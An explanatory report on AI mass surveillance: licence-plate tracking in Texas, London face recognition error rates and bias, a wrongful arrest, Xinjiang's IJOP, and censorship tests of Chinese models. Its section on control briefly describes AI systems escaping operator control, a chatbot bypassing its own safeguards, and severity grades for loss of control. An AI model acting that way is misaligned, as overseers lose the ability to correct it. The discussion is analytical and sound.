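# AI mass surveillance today and what it shows about risks from more general AI

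## What counts as AI mass surveillance, and what is a narrow system?

AI mass surveillance is the use of AI to monitor all or much of a population without prior suspicion of each person. The software recognises faces in street video, reads number plates, joins records from separate databases and sorts social media posts. Police forces and intelligence agencies run much of it, generally for purposes few people would object to in the abstract, such as catching smugglers or finding fugitives. Most of these systems do one kind of task, but AI developers are also building models that can do a very wide range of tasks. It is tempting to predict the effects of those models from the record of surveillance, because it shows what people in power have already done with AI.

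Targeted surveillance, by contrast, monitors particular people because of a specific suspicion. A wiretap on a suspected smuggler is targeted, whereas a camera network that records every car on a highway and keeps the records for possible later use is mass surveillance.

### A drive home in Texas

In March 2022, Alek Schott was driving home to the Houston area from a business trip when sheriff's deputies stopped his pickup outside San Antonio. They held him for more than an hour, searched the truck and found nothing. A deputy told him he had drifted over a lane marking. The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) found that the deputies had actually stopped him because of a tip from the US Border Patrol.

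The Border Patrol's cameras photograph the license plates of passing cars near the Mexican and Canadian borders and far into the interior. Software reads the plate number in each photograph and records the location, and an algorithm flags routes that look unusual. Federal agents knew that Schott had spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from Mexico, and that he had met a female colleague there in the morning.

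A former Border Patrol official described the program to Tau and Burke as a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done: form hunches about smugglers' routes and then find a legal basis for a stop. That describes the reasoning fairly, but it leaves out how much less work each check now takes. Police used to need suspicion both to justify watching someone and to decide where to spend their time, since following a car takes officers all day and no force could do that for drivers picked at random. Once cameras and software are in place, checking one more car takes almost no work, so police can watch everybody first and use the analysis to decide whom to suspect. Automated analysis turns targeted surveillance into mass surveillance this way, even if nobody decides to watch the whole population.

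### The limit that AI removes

East Germany shows how many people mass surveillance required when it was done by hand. By 1988 the Stasi, its secret police, had more than 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive (BStU). The country had about 16 million inhabitants, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so there was one watcher for every 57 people. At that ratio the United States would need around six million watchers. Even with its numbers, the Stasi had to choose its targets. It inspected the mail systematically but directed its eavesdropping and secret break-ins at critics of the regime.

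Computers made it easy to collect people's messages long before they made it easy to read them. In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) cite press reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting nearly 200 million text messages a day more than a decade ago. At five seconds a message, about 35,000 people would have to work an eight-hour shift to read one day's messages.

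The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected far more data than it could use. Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the collection, the only success the agency could show Congress was finding one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the original reporting, adds that London has cameras everywhere but hardly anyone watches the recordings.

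In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), security writer Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance, which reveals where you went and whom you met, from spying, which reveals what you said. The internet had already automated surveillance in this sense, but spying still required a person to listen to recordings and interpret them. Language models can now do that for a small fraction of an analyst's wage. An interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) similarly said that the limitation "used to be on collection, and is now on analysis capabilities."

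An AI system that can read everything may still misread some of it. Schneier acknowledged that the tools of 2023 missed important things and got others wrong, as human listeners do. By August 2026, Ball thought existing language models were more than capable of compiling intelligence on a protest movement and advising police on whom to seize. He drew on months of interviews with police, former intelligence agents and people in the AI industry, but the operation he describes is hypothetical.

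### Five steps from a camera to an arrest

Surveillance systems differ a good deal in their parts, but most of them do some or all of five things, in roughly this order.

1. Collect: record data about people. The Border Patrol hides plate readers in the orange and yellow barrels that line American roadworks.
2. Identify: attach a record to a particular person. In Beijing a camera system recognised a debtor, Lao Duan, by his face at a major intersection, according to Schneier and Penney's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026).
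3. Link: join records from separate databases into one profile, a process known as data fusion. US immigration officers have used utility records, driving licences and number plates to profile millions of residents, as the ACLU and CDT recount.
4. Infer: draw a conclusion that no single record contains. The FBI bought access to a tool that scans the wording of social media posts to estimate the "likely attitudes of the targets".
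5. Act: do something to the person. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, at the Border Patrol's request, questioned him about his route and arrested him over the cash he was carrying. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

A mistake at one step causes mistakes in the next. If face matching, which compares a face with stored ones, picks the wrong man, every record linked to him afterwards is about the wrong person. Linking databases also encourages more linking, because each new database makes the others more useful. *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers To Pull Over* (Cushing, 2026) describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial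 activity alongside other data and passing the results to local police.

AI has most reduced the effort needed for the three middle steps. Acting still takes people, and a deputy who spends an hour searching one pickup cannot stop another in that time. This limits the number of stops, though perhaps not permanently. After recognising Lao Duan, the Beijing system also acted, putting his face, name and citizen number on a large electronic billboard nearby with a message that he was untrustworthy.

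### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

A narrow system is an AI system built for one kind of task, such as matching faces or reading number plates. A general-purpose model can do many tasks without being built separately for each one. The familiar example is a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and gives chess programs as an example of narrow systems.

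A system is narrow if it can do only a small range of tasks, however many people it affects. A license plate reader can only read plates, but it can read the plates of every driver in a country.

For years surveillance was easy to classify because the systems that watched people were narrow. Language models have made the distinction less clear by taking over the work of linking records and drawing inferences from them. Location trails, browsing records and posts come in different formats, and combining them used to take teams of analysts weeks. The ACLU and CDT argue that a language model can process them together and produce an account of where a person works, where they worship and what they say online. Their brief is advocacy, and its most alarming passages concern what the tools could do. The uses it lists as already under way are more modest, such as picking out leads for immigration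 officers and searching social media posts for particular views. Still, it describes a plausible division of labour, in which a narrow system reads a licence plate and a general-purpose model infers what the journey reveals about the driver.

The same model may be doing unrelated work elsewhere. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that US defence and security agencies were using its language model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States. He argued that powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The two sides disagreed about what a model the department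 already had should be allowed to read, so the dispute arose without anyone building a surveillance product.

The line between narrow and general-purpose systems has never been perfectly sharp. Bengio and colleagues count programs that predict the structure of molecules as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt them to a range of related tasks. It usually makes more sense to classify each component of a surveillance system separately than to give the whole system a single label.

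### The quarrel over "misuse"

Misuse means people using a working system in ways that harm others or violate their rights, whether or not the law permits it. Counting legal uses as misuse is contentious. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency of the Border Patrol, told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a strict policy framework, federal law and the constitution. On this view, using the system to find suspicious drivers is policing, not misuse, because the state set it up for that purpose.

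How well it finds them is uncertain. One former agent claimed he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure that was based on plate patterns alone, and the deputy who searched Schott's truck said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens." These are recollections and an offhand comment, so they don't establish a success rate.

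The law does not settle the argument either, because American courts disagree about what it permits. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In an older case, *United States v. Knotts*, the Supreme Court let police follow one car with a radio beeper because anyone can see a car on a public road. On 1 October 2026, a federal court in Oklahoma declined to extend that reasoning to license plate databases. According to Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search*, a Tulsa County deputy had looked up a rental car in a plate database before seeing anything particularly suspicious, and got back more than 50 location records covering about 30 days. The court held that the deputy needed a warrant.

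Police found a substantial quantity of methamphetamine when they stopped the driver who won that ruling. The court acknowledged that "nearly every court" before it had ruled the other way, according to Mondaq's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated The Fourth Amendment*. Twelve days later, Nishar and Crocker (2026) reported in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that a California trial court had dismissed a challenge to San Jose's use of the same kind of warrantless search.

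Schott also won a limited victory. A federal jury found the county liable on 28 September 2026, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), published by his lawyers at the Institute for Justice. The jury awarded him the $76 he had asked for, a dollar for each minute of the stop. It found fault with the stop, the detention and the search, but not with the plate readers themselves, according to STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver’s Rights* (2026).

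Under a purely legal test, the same database search would therefore be misuse in Tulsa and acceptable in San Jose. Such a test would also allow any surveillance that the law does not yet prohibit. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and when the department demanded "any lawful use" of Claude, Amodei objected that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. A test of motive is no better. Bengio and colleagues use the term "malicious use", which requires an intention to cause harm, so it would not cover a search by an officer who sincerely hoped to catch a smuggler.

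The broad definition also has a drawback. People who think the stops are worth the trouble will deny that they violate anyone's rights, so anyone who calls a program misuse has to defend that claim each time.

### Two kinds of control

In the Texas cases, the systems did roughly what their operators wanted. Loss of control is a different kind of failure, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, and apply the term only to systems that escape everyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

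Other people use the phrase more loosely. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it includes a chatbot bypassing one of its own safeguards. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research has proposed grading such events by severity. The mildest grade, deviation, covers harm without national consequences. Bounded loss of control means severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and strict loss of control means permanent damage that is as severe as possible.

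One case falls awkwardly between misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control gradually weakens. A police force that stops whichever cars the algorithm flags, and no longer knows why, has partly lost control in this way, even though the AI isn't resisting anyone.

Surveillance more directly risks concentrating power, by helping a small group use AI to gain lasting control over a society. "Long-term control" can therefore mean two things that are easily confused: the control some people keep over others by using AI, for decades or indefinitely, and the control people keep over AI systems as those systems become more capable. Better control over AI systems can make it easier for some people to control others. A surveillance system that follows every instruction is an engineering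 success, but following every instruction also makes it an excellent tool for a regime that wants obedient citizens.

Schott's hour by the roadside is good evidence of how officials may treat people once surveillance becomes cheap. Its relevance to machines that nobody can correct, or to a government that nobody can remove, is much less clear. How reliably can we judge the risks of more general AI from the misuse of today's mostly narrow systems?

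## How does face recognition pick a person out of a crowd, and how often is it wrong?

What AI surveillance shows about the risks from more general AI depends partly on how well today's narrow systems work, because a camera that flags the wrong person does a different kind of harm from one that reliably flags the right one. Face recognition is a good place to start because police forces and government laboratories publish figures on its errors.

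On 12 February 2026 the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, set up cameras at Oxford Circus, in the city's shopping district. In under five hours the system scanned about 41,000 faces and compared each one with the 17,282 entries on that day's watchlist, the set of known faces police were looking for. That makes roughly 700 million comparisons. The Met's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists nine alerts, all of them correct, and two arrests.

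### From a photograph to a match

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the four steps the software takes to get from a crowd to an alert. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from companies around the world.

1. Detect: find a face in the picture and straighten it.
2. Convert: turn the face into a list of numbers, known as a template. A neural network, a program that has learned from a large number of example photographs, does this. Training teaches it to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for two different people.
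3. Compare: calculate a similarity score between the new template and a stored one.
4. Decide: report a match if the score reaches the match threshold, a cut-off that the operator chooses.

Developers choose their own scoring scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) stresses that scores are not probabilities, so a score at the Met's threshold of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64% chance that the match is correct.

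A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one comparison, checking a face against a single stored template. Police searches are one-to-many. The software checks a face against every entry on a watchlist or in a database, and each entry is another chance to be wrong. Suppose f is the probability that two different people produce a match, and N is the number of stored faces. The probability that someone who isn't in the database matches somebody who is, as given in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, is

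1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when f is very small. If f is one in a million, a phone will almost never open for a stranger. Against a watchlist of 10,000, the same software would raise a false alert for about one passer-by in a hundred.

Raising the threshold lowers f, but the system also misses more of the people it should find, because a blurred or badly lit picture of the right person may score too low. The UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, measured this trade-off in the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, made by the German company Cognitec. For its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody pictures. With no threshold, the right person came top in 99.91% of searches. There were no false matches with a threshold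 of 0.9, but the software found the right person only 91.9% of the time.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep a version of the technology known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects.

### Ten false alerts in a year

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false. Officers made 962 arrests. The force's report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of all alerts, false alerts were 0.48%, about 1,500 times as high.

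Both figures are correct. The cameras have about a 1 in 315,000 chance of picking out a shopper by mistake, which is the figure she may want to know. About 1 in 208 alerts was wrong, and an officer who has just received an alert needs to know that rate.

The number of false alerts per face scanned will look tiny for almost any usable system, because hardly anyone in a crowd resembles a person on the watchlist. An officer can't use it to judge how far to trust an alert. The share of alerts that are false has a different weakness, because it depends on how many wanted people walk past. The Met sends most of its cameras to crime hotspots, and about one face in 1,500 set off a correct alert. If people on the watchlist had been a hundred times rarer in those crowds, the system would have raised about 31 alerts, and the same 10 mistakes would have made up nearly a third of them. Moving the cameras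 to quieter streets could therefore make alerts much less reliable, even with the same software.

Neither rate includes people on the watchlist whom the system missed. The Met can't count them, because a missed match leaves no record. Testers can, by sending people whose faces they know past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a rival live system on video of volunteers walking past police cameras in central London. The system recognised them 89% of the time at a threshold that some police deployments have used. The hit rate varied by place and day. It was 93% in the Piccadilly Circus footage and 84% on one day in Oxford Street.

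A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest either. There were fewer than half as many arrests as alerts, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some are on the list so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order. In July 2025 the cameras picked out a registered sex offender in Lewisham, who went to prison after officers found he was using a private browsing app his order prohibited.

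The false alerts that year did limited harm. Officers stopped six of the ten people, spoke to each for under five minutes, and arrested none. Shaun Thompson did take the force to court over a stop in February 2024, before this period. The technology has also improved. False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South East Londoner.

### The same error rate with a billion faces

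The Met makes few mistakes partly because its list is short. Its 2026 log opens on 6 January with a watchlist of 16,843, so 16,800 is a reasonable guess for the year before. That gives an estimate of the error rate for each comparison:

- 3,147,436 faces × 16,800 entries ≈ 53 billion comparisons
- 10 false alerts ÷ 53 billion comparisons ≈ 2 in 10 billion

Software with that error rate made ten mistakes in a year in London. If an investigator used equally accurate software to search 1.2 billion images, the size of one American database, each search would produce roughly 0.2 false matches on average (the error rate multiplied by the number of images). Ten searches a day would produce about two false matches a day.

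The true figure could be very different. Investigators often have to work with poor images, and they choose their own algorithms and thresholds. Some algorithms also adjust their scores to keep the false match rate roughly constant as the database grows. For those algorithms, multiplying by the size of the database gives the wrong answer. NIST seems to give an algorithm from NEC, the Met's supplier, as an example.

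False alert rates vary widely between products, even when the watchlists are the same length. With a watchlist of 18,000, NPL estimated that the Corsight system would raise a false alert for one passer-by in 5,700. Over the Met's 3.1 million faces, that would be about 550 false alerts instead of 10. The estimate is rough, because only three volunteers set off false alerts in the test, and the list was ten times as long. Raising the threshold from 55 to 61 removed those errors. A claim that face recognition is "99.9% accurate" means very little without the name of the product, the threshold and the size of the list.

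### Who gets matched by mistake

False matches are much more common for some groups than for others. When NPL tested the Cognitec software, the gap was wide at a threshold of 0.8 but disappeared at 0.9, because the software made no false matches at that setting.

| Group | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
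| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At 0.8, the rate was 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women. The exact ratio between the white and black figures is unreliable because the whole test included only 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so the white figure of 0.04% can't represent more than one or two errors. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant.

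The Police National Database holds around 19 million custody photographs, about a hundred times as many as the test database. If this algorithm's errors grow with the number of faces, most searches at a threshold of 0.8 for a black suspect who isn't in the police database would return at least one wrong person.

Missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Bad photography causes many of the misses, such as when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. This may be because the developer trained it on too few faces from the first group. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, so groups with higher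 scores get more false matches.

Grother reports, for example, that in one-to-one comparisons of men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm mistook two men born in Eastern Europe for the same person about once in 24,000 comparisons. It made the same mistake with two men born in West Africa about once in 1,550.

The gaps can be larger in one-to-many searches. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another case the gap was no more than threefold. Part of the 200-fold difference arose because the database contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and therefore more potential lookalikes. But it contained fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group,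 the false match rate per stored face was roughly 50 to 60 times the Eastern European rate for both East Asian and West African women.

Some of this is due to old software. The national database was still running the version that NPL tested, which Cognitec released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular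 meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Met's live system uses different software, and its record is harder to interpret. Eight of the ten people it falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten cases are too few to measure a bias precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false alerts that involve black people runs from 44% to 97%. But even 44% is well above black people's share of London's population. Chance would plausibly explain this only if about 44% or more of the people walking past the cameras were black. That may be true at some sites, but it is a strong assumption to make about all of them.

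The makeup of the watchlist could also explain the difference. If it contained a high proportion of black people, black passers-by would face more potential false matches even with an algorithm that treated every group alike. Ten cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Earlier testing gives the Met some support. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, noted that NPL had found no statistically significant differences between groups in the Met's live system at thresholds of 0.6 or above, and the Met uses 0.64. This evidence is limited, because a test that produces hardly any false alerts can't show much about who gets them. The deployment log adds 17 confirmed false alerts between January and mid-October 2026, so a combined count by ethnicity would be more informative than the ten cases alone.

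### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Live face recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist while officers stand nearby. After an alert, an officer can look at the person and ask for identification. Retrospective face recognition searches a database of known faces for a match to a stored image of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. A false match may send police to the home of someone who was nowhere near the crime.

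A facial recognition error led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, on 8 January 2026, the date given in Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. He was working at home in Southampton when police handcuffed him over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. Police still held him for nearly ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

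Choudhury says that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard, and that officers laughed when he asked whether the picture looked anything like him.

The Cognitec software had matched the burglar with a custody photograph of Choudhury in the Police National Database. Police had the photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him before, in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They took no further action against him but kept the picture. Now they have a second one, and he worries that it will lead to more arrests.

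Thames Valley Police, which arrested Choudhury, denies that the arrest was unlawful. It says the investigating officers compared the images themselves and decided that he matched the suspect. But the force also told him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

These two statements are compatible, because the officers' check was not independent of the software. An algorithm that searches millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect will return lookalikes, which makes the officer's comparison unusually difficult. People are also bad at comparing strangers' faces. Grother rates leading algorithms as far better at it, although a person may do better at ruling someone out from a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures. The Metropolitan Police also promises that a human will always review a retrospective match. That review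 offers less protection than it seems to unless the reviewer actively looks for reasons to reject the match.

The search method can make this worse. A live system raises an alert only when a score reaches the threshold. Investigators can switch the threshold off and ask for a fixed number of the closest faces. The software will then return candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is the wrong person. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate for such searches at 100%. NPL's success rate of 99.91% applies only to searches for people who were in the database.

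Police run about 25,000 searches of the national database each month. In December 2025 the association of police and crime commissioners in England and Wales said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design". Police arrested Choudhury about a month later, and his solicitor, Gould (2026), concluded that the bias had now harmed someone.

Police have wrongly held other people after face recognition errors. South Wales Police paid damages in January 2026 to a black man they had held for 13 hours, and American police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Choudhury wants police to be more open about how many such arrests there have been. Without a count, nobody can work out an error rate for retrospective searches as they can for the Met's live cameras.

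### Being watched by a system that works

Police and developers can do a lot about errors by replacing old software, raising thresholds and refusing to arrest anyone on a match alone. The best algorithms are already very good. In a demonstration, Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it using later pictures of him, including a full profile. He says the remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, injuries, children and long gaps since the stored photograph was taken.

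None of this addresses the objection to the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch says live face recognition risks making London feel like "an open prison". More than 99.9% of the faces the Met scanned in the year to September 2025 set off no alert, and the objection is mainly that the police checked these people even though they were not suspects.

In response, the Met points out that it immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, and says that 85% of Londoners support its use of the technology. According to the BBC, the survey question was only about using it to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who are a risk to themselves. Someone could approve of those aims and still dislike having their face scanned on the way to the shops. Deletion prevents the cameras from building up a record of where everyone goes, but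 it is a policy that a later police chief or government could change while keeping the same cameras.

Better accuracy could lead to more surveillance. False alerts usually increase with the length of the watchlist, which limits how many people the police can practically look for at once. If developers cut the error rate per comparison to a tenth, a force could use a list ten times as long without making more mistakes. The Met's list has grown only modestly, from 16,843 entries in early January 2026 to 18,561 in mid-October. But better accuracy would also help a government that wanted to find everyone who had ever attended a protest.

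## How do authoritarian governments use AI to watch people?

Authoritarian governments buy much the same technology as the Metropolitan Police, but they face fewer limits on whom they look for and what they do to the people they find. The best-documented example is Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The Chinese government sharply escalated its repression there in 2016 and held an estimated one million people in "political education" camps. A computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) helped officials choose whom to investigate.

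### From an electricity meter to a camp

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects police to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, which describes a version of the app released in November 2017.

The platform starts by collecting data on everyone in the region. Cameras and checkpoints report where people, cars and phones go, and some checkpoints secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones. Petrol stations report who bought fuel for which car. Officials collect more details during home visits, including each person's blood type and exact height. The system files all of this under the person's identity card number.

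Software then looks for anything out of the ordinary. In the 2017 version, these were some of the things that could set off an investigation:

- using more electricity than normal
- buying petrol for a car registered to somebody else
- having a phone, identity card or car that the system had lost track of
- staying abroad "for too long"
- being related to someone who had just got a new phone number

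The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The government justified the system as a defence against terrorism, but most of what the app flags has no clear connection to terrorism.

When the system flags someone, the app sends a task to an officer's phone. If the person was flagged for their electricity use, the officer asks them for an explanation and picks the answer from a menu, which includes new appliances, building work, farming and "no explanation". The officer then reports whether police should look into the person further. The process is faster at checkpoints. When the system recognises someone it has been set to find, the app can show officers an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

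Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. A big data platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then assessed them and made the final decision to send them to camps.

According to a leaked government bulletin reported in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang over six days in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. They put only 2,096, or 9%, under "preventative surveillance". The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

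Unlike the false alerts in London, a flag in Xinjiang could be accurate and still lead to an innocent person being sent to a camp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones came with it installed in the country where he lived, and she sent a receipt for the phone, but the authorities still took him to a camp.

The software may have been quite crude. Human Rights Watch could not see inside the central system, but much of it seemed to be simple rules of the form "if a, then b". The platform helped officials decide whom to visit, but they still had to make the visits, which took an enormous amount of work. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people in Xinjiang. If all of them served at once, there would be one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's ratio even without counting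 the police.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question. This unquestioning obedience resembles passive loss of control, except that commanders imposed it on purpose.

More recent evidence shows that the surveillance continues but reveals less about how it works. Some camps appear to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of Turkic Muslims remain in prison, according to Human Rights Watch's *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026). C4ADS, a Washington research group, still describes the IJOP as in use in *Hardwired Repression* (2026). *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), also from C4ADS, analysed government purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong and found police bureaus buying AI-enabled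 biometric equipment. Such records are good evidence of what the state wanted and paid for, but they can't show what triggers a flag today, and the detailed rules that Human Rights Watch published are nine years old.

### Testing Chinese models with 200 pictures

A December 2025 study by Ryan and colleagues, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, covers censorship, minority languages, policing, courts and prisons. Its evidence is much stronger for some of these topics than for others.

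The strongest part is an experiment that tested how AI models describe politically sensitive pictures. The researchers collected 200 pictures. About 160 showed sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and protests for Uyghur rights, and the rest were controls. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each picture and explain its likely significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Then they counted refusals, looked for missing or loaded words, and measured how much the answers differed between languages and between models.

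Alibaba's model Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the sensitive prompts when used through Alibaba's own service. The same model answered 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese when an American company hosted it. Alibaba's service therefore seems to filter prompts and answers, while the refusals that remained on the American-hosted version probably come from the model's training. Alibaba's service also refused 15% of the control prompts, which were mainly about protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations.

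Some of the other changes are harder for users to notice. When asked in English about a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, Baidu's model Ernie mentioned the group's persecution. Its answer in simplified Chinese urged the reader to resist "the infiltration of cults". OpenAI's ChatGPT also seemed to hold back on sensitive pictures, though perhaps for reasons such as privacy.

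The software that censors posts can also watch the people who write them. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, advertises a moderation system that gives users risk scores and can monitor chats between colleagues. But companies still need people to catch satire and coded criticism. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements for censors and found that the most common pay was $420 to $840 a month. Some employers wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan.

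Most commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean badly because few customers use these languages. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models for them. Its stated aim is to monitor public opinion among speakers in China and abroad. ASPI reports that some of this technology is already being tested, but the laboratory's website describes research goals and doesn't establish that police use the finished product.

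### Police, courts and prisons

The study relies heavily on official publicity for its evidence on policing. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's "City Brain", which combines cameras with other city data, had spotted a fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. In a 2023 tender, a local government in Shanghai sought software for the town of Zhangjiang that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The arrest is a result that police reported, but the DeepSeek announcement doesn't show how much the model helps, and the tender shows only what a local government wanted to buy.

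Evidence from the courts is better, because two academics had inside access to Shanghai's 206 System, which makes recommendations on arrest, bail and sentencing. Using data from 2018 to 2021, they found that the system used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told the defence only the final recommendation.

Shanghai prosecutors also have a newer system that uses language models. If it recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. A person still makes the decision, but agreeing with the machine is less work than overruling it. Defendants can't expect much help from judges either, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

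Claims about AI in prisons are the hardest to judge. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a face recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. One company advertises software that scores a prisoner's "degree of viciousness". Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what such products can do. But if prison officers believe the score, a prisoner labelled vicious will suffer for it even if the software doesn't work.

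### Hong Kong turns on face recognition

On 16 November 2026 Hong Kong police added face recognition to SmartView, their network of cameras in public places. They have installed about 5,000 cameras and plan to have 60,000 by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. SmartView already takes in about 6,000 feeds from other public bodies, according to The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026), so the whole network would grow less sharply, to between five and six times its current size. The first shopping malls are due to connect their cameras by the end of 2026.

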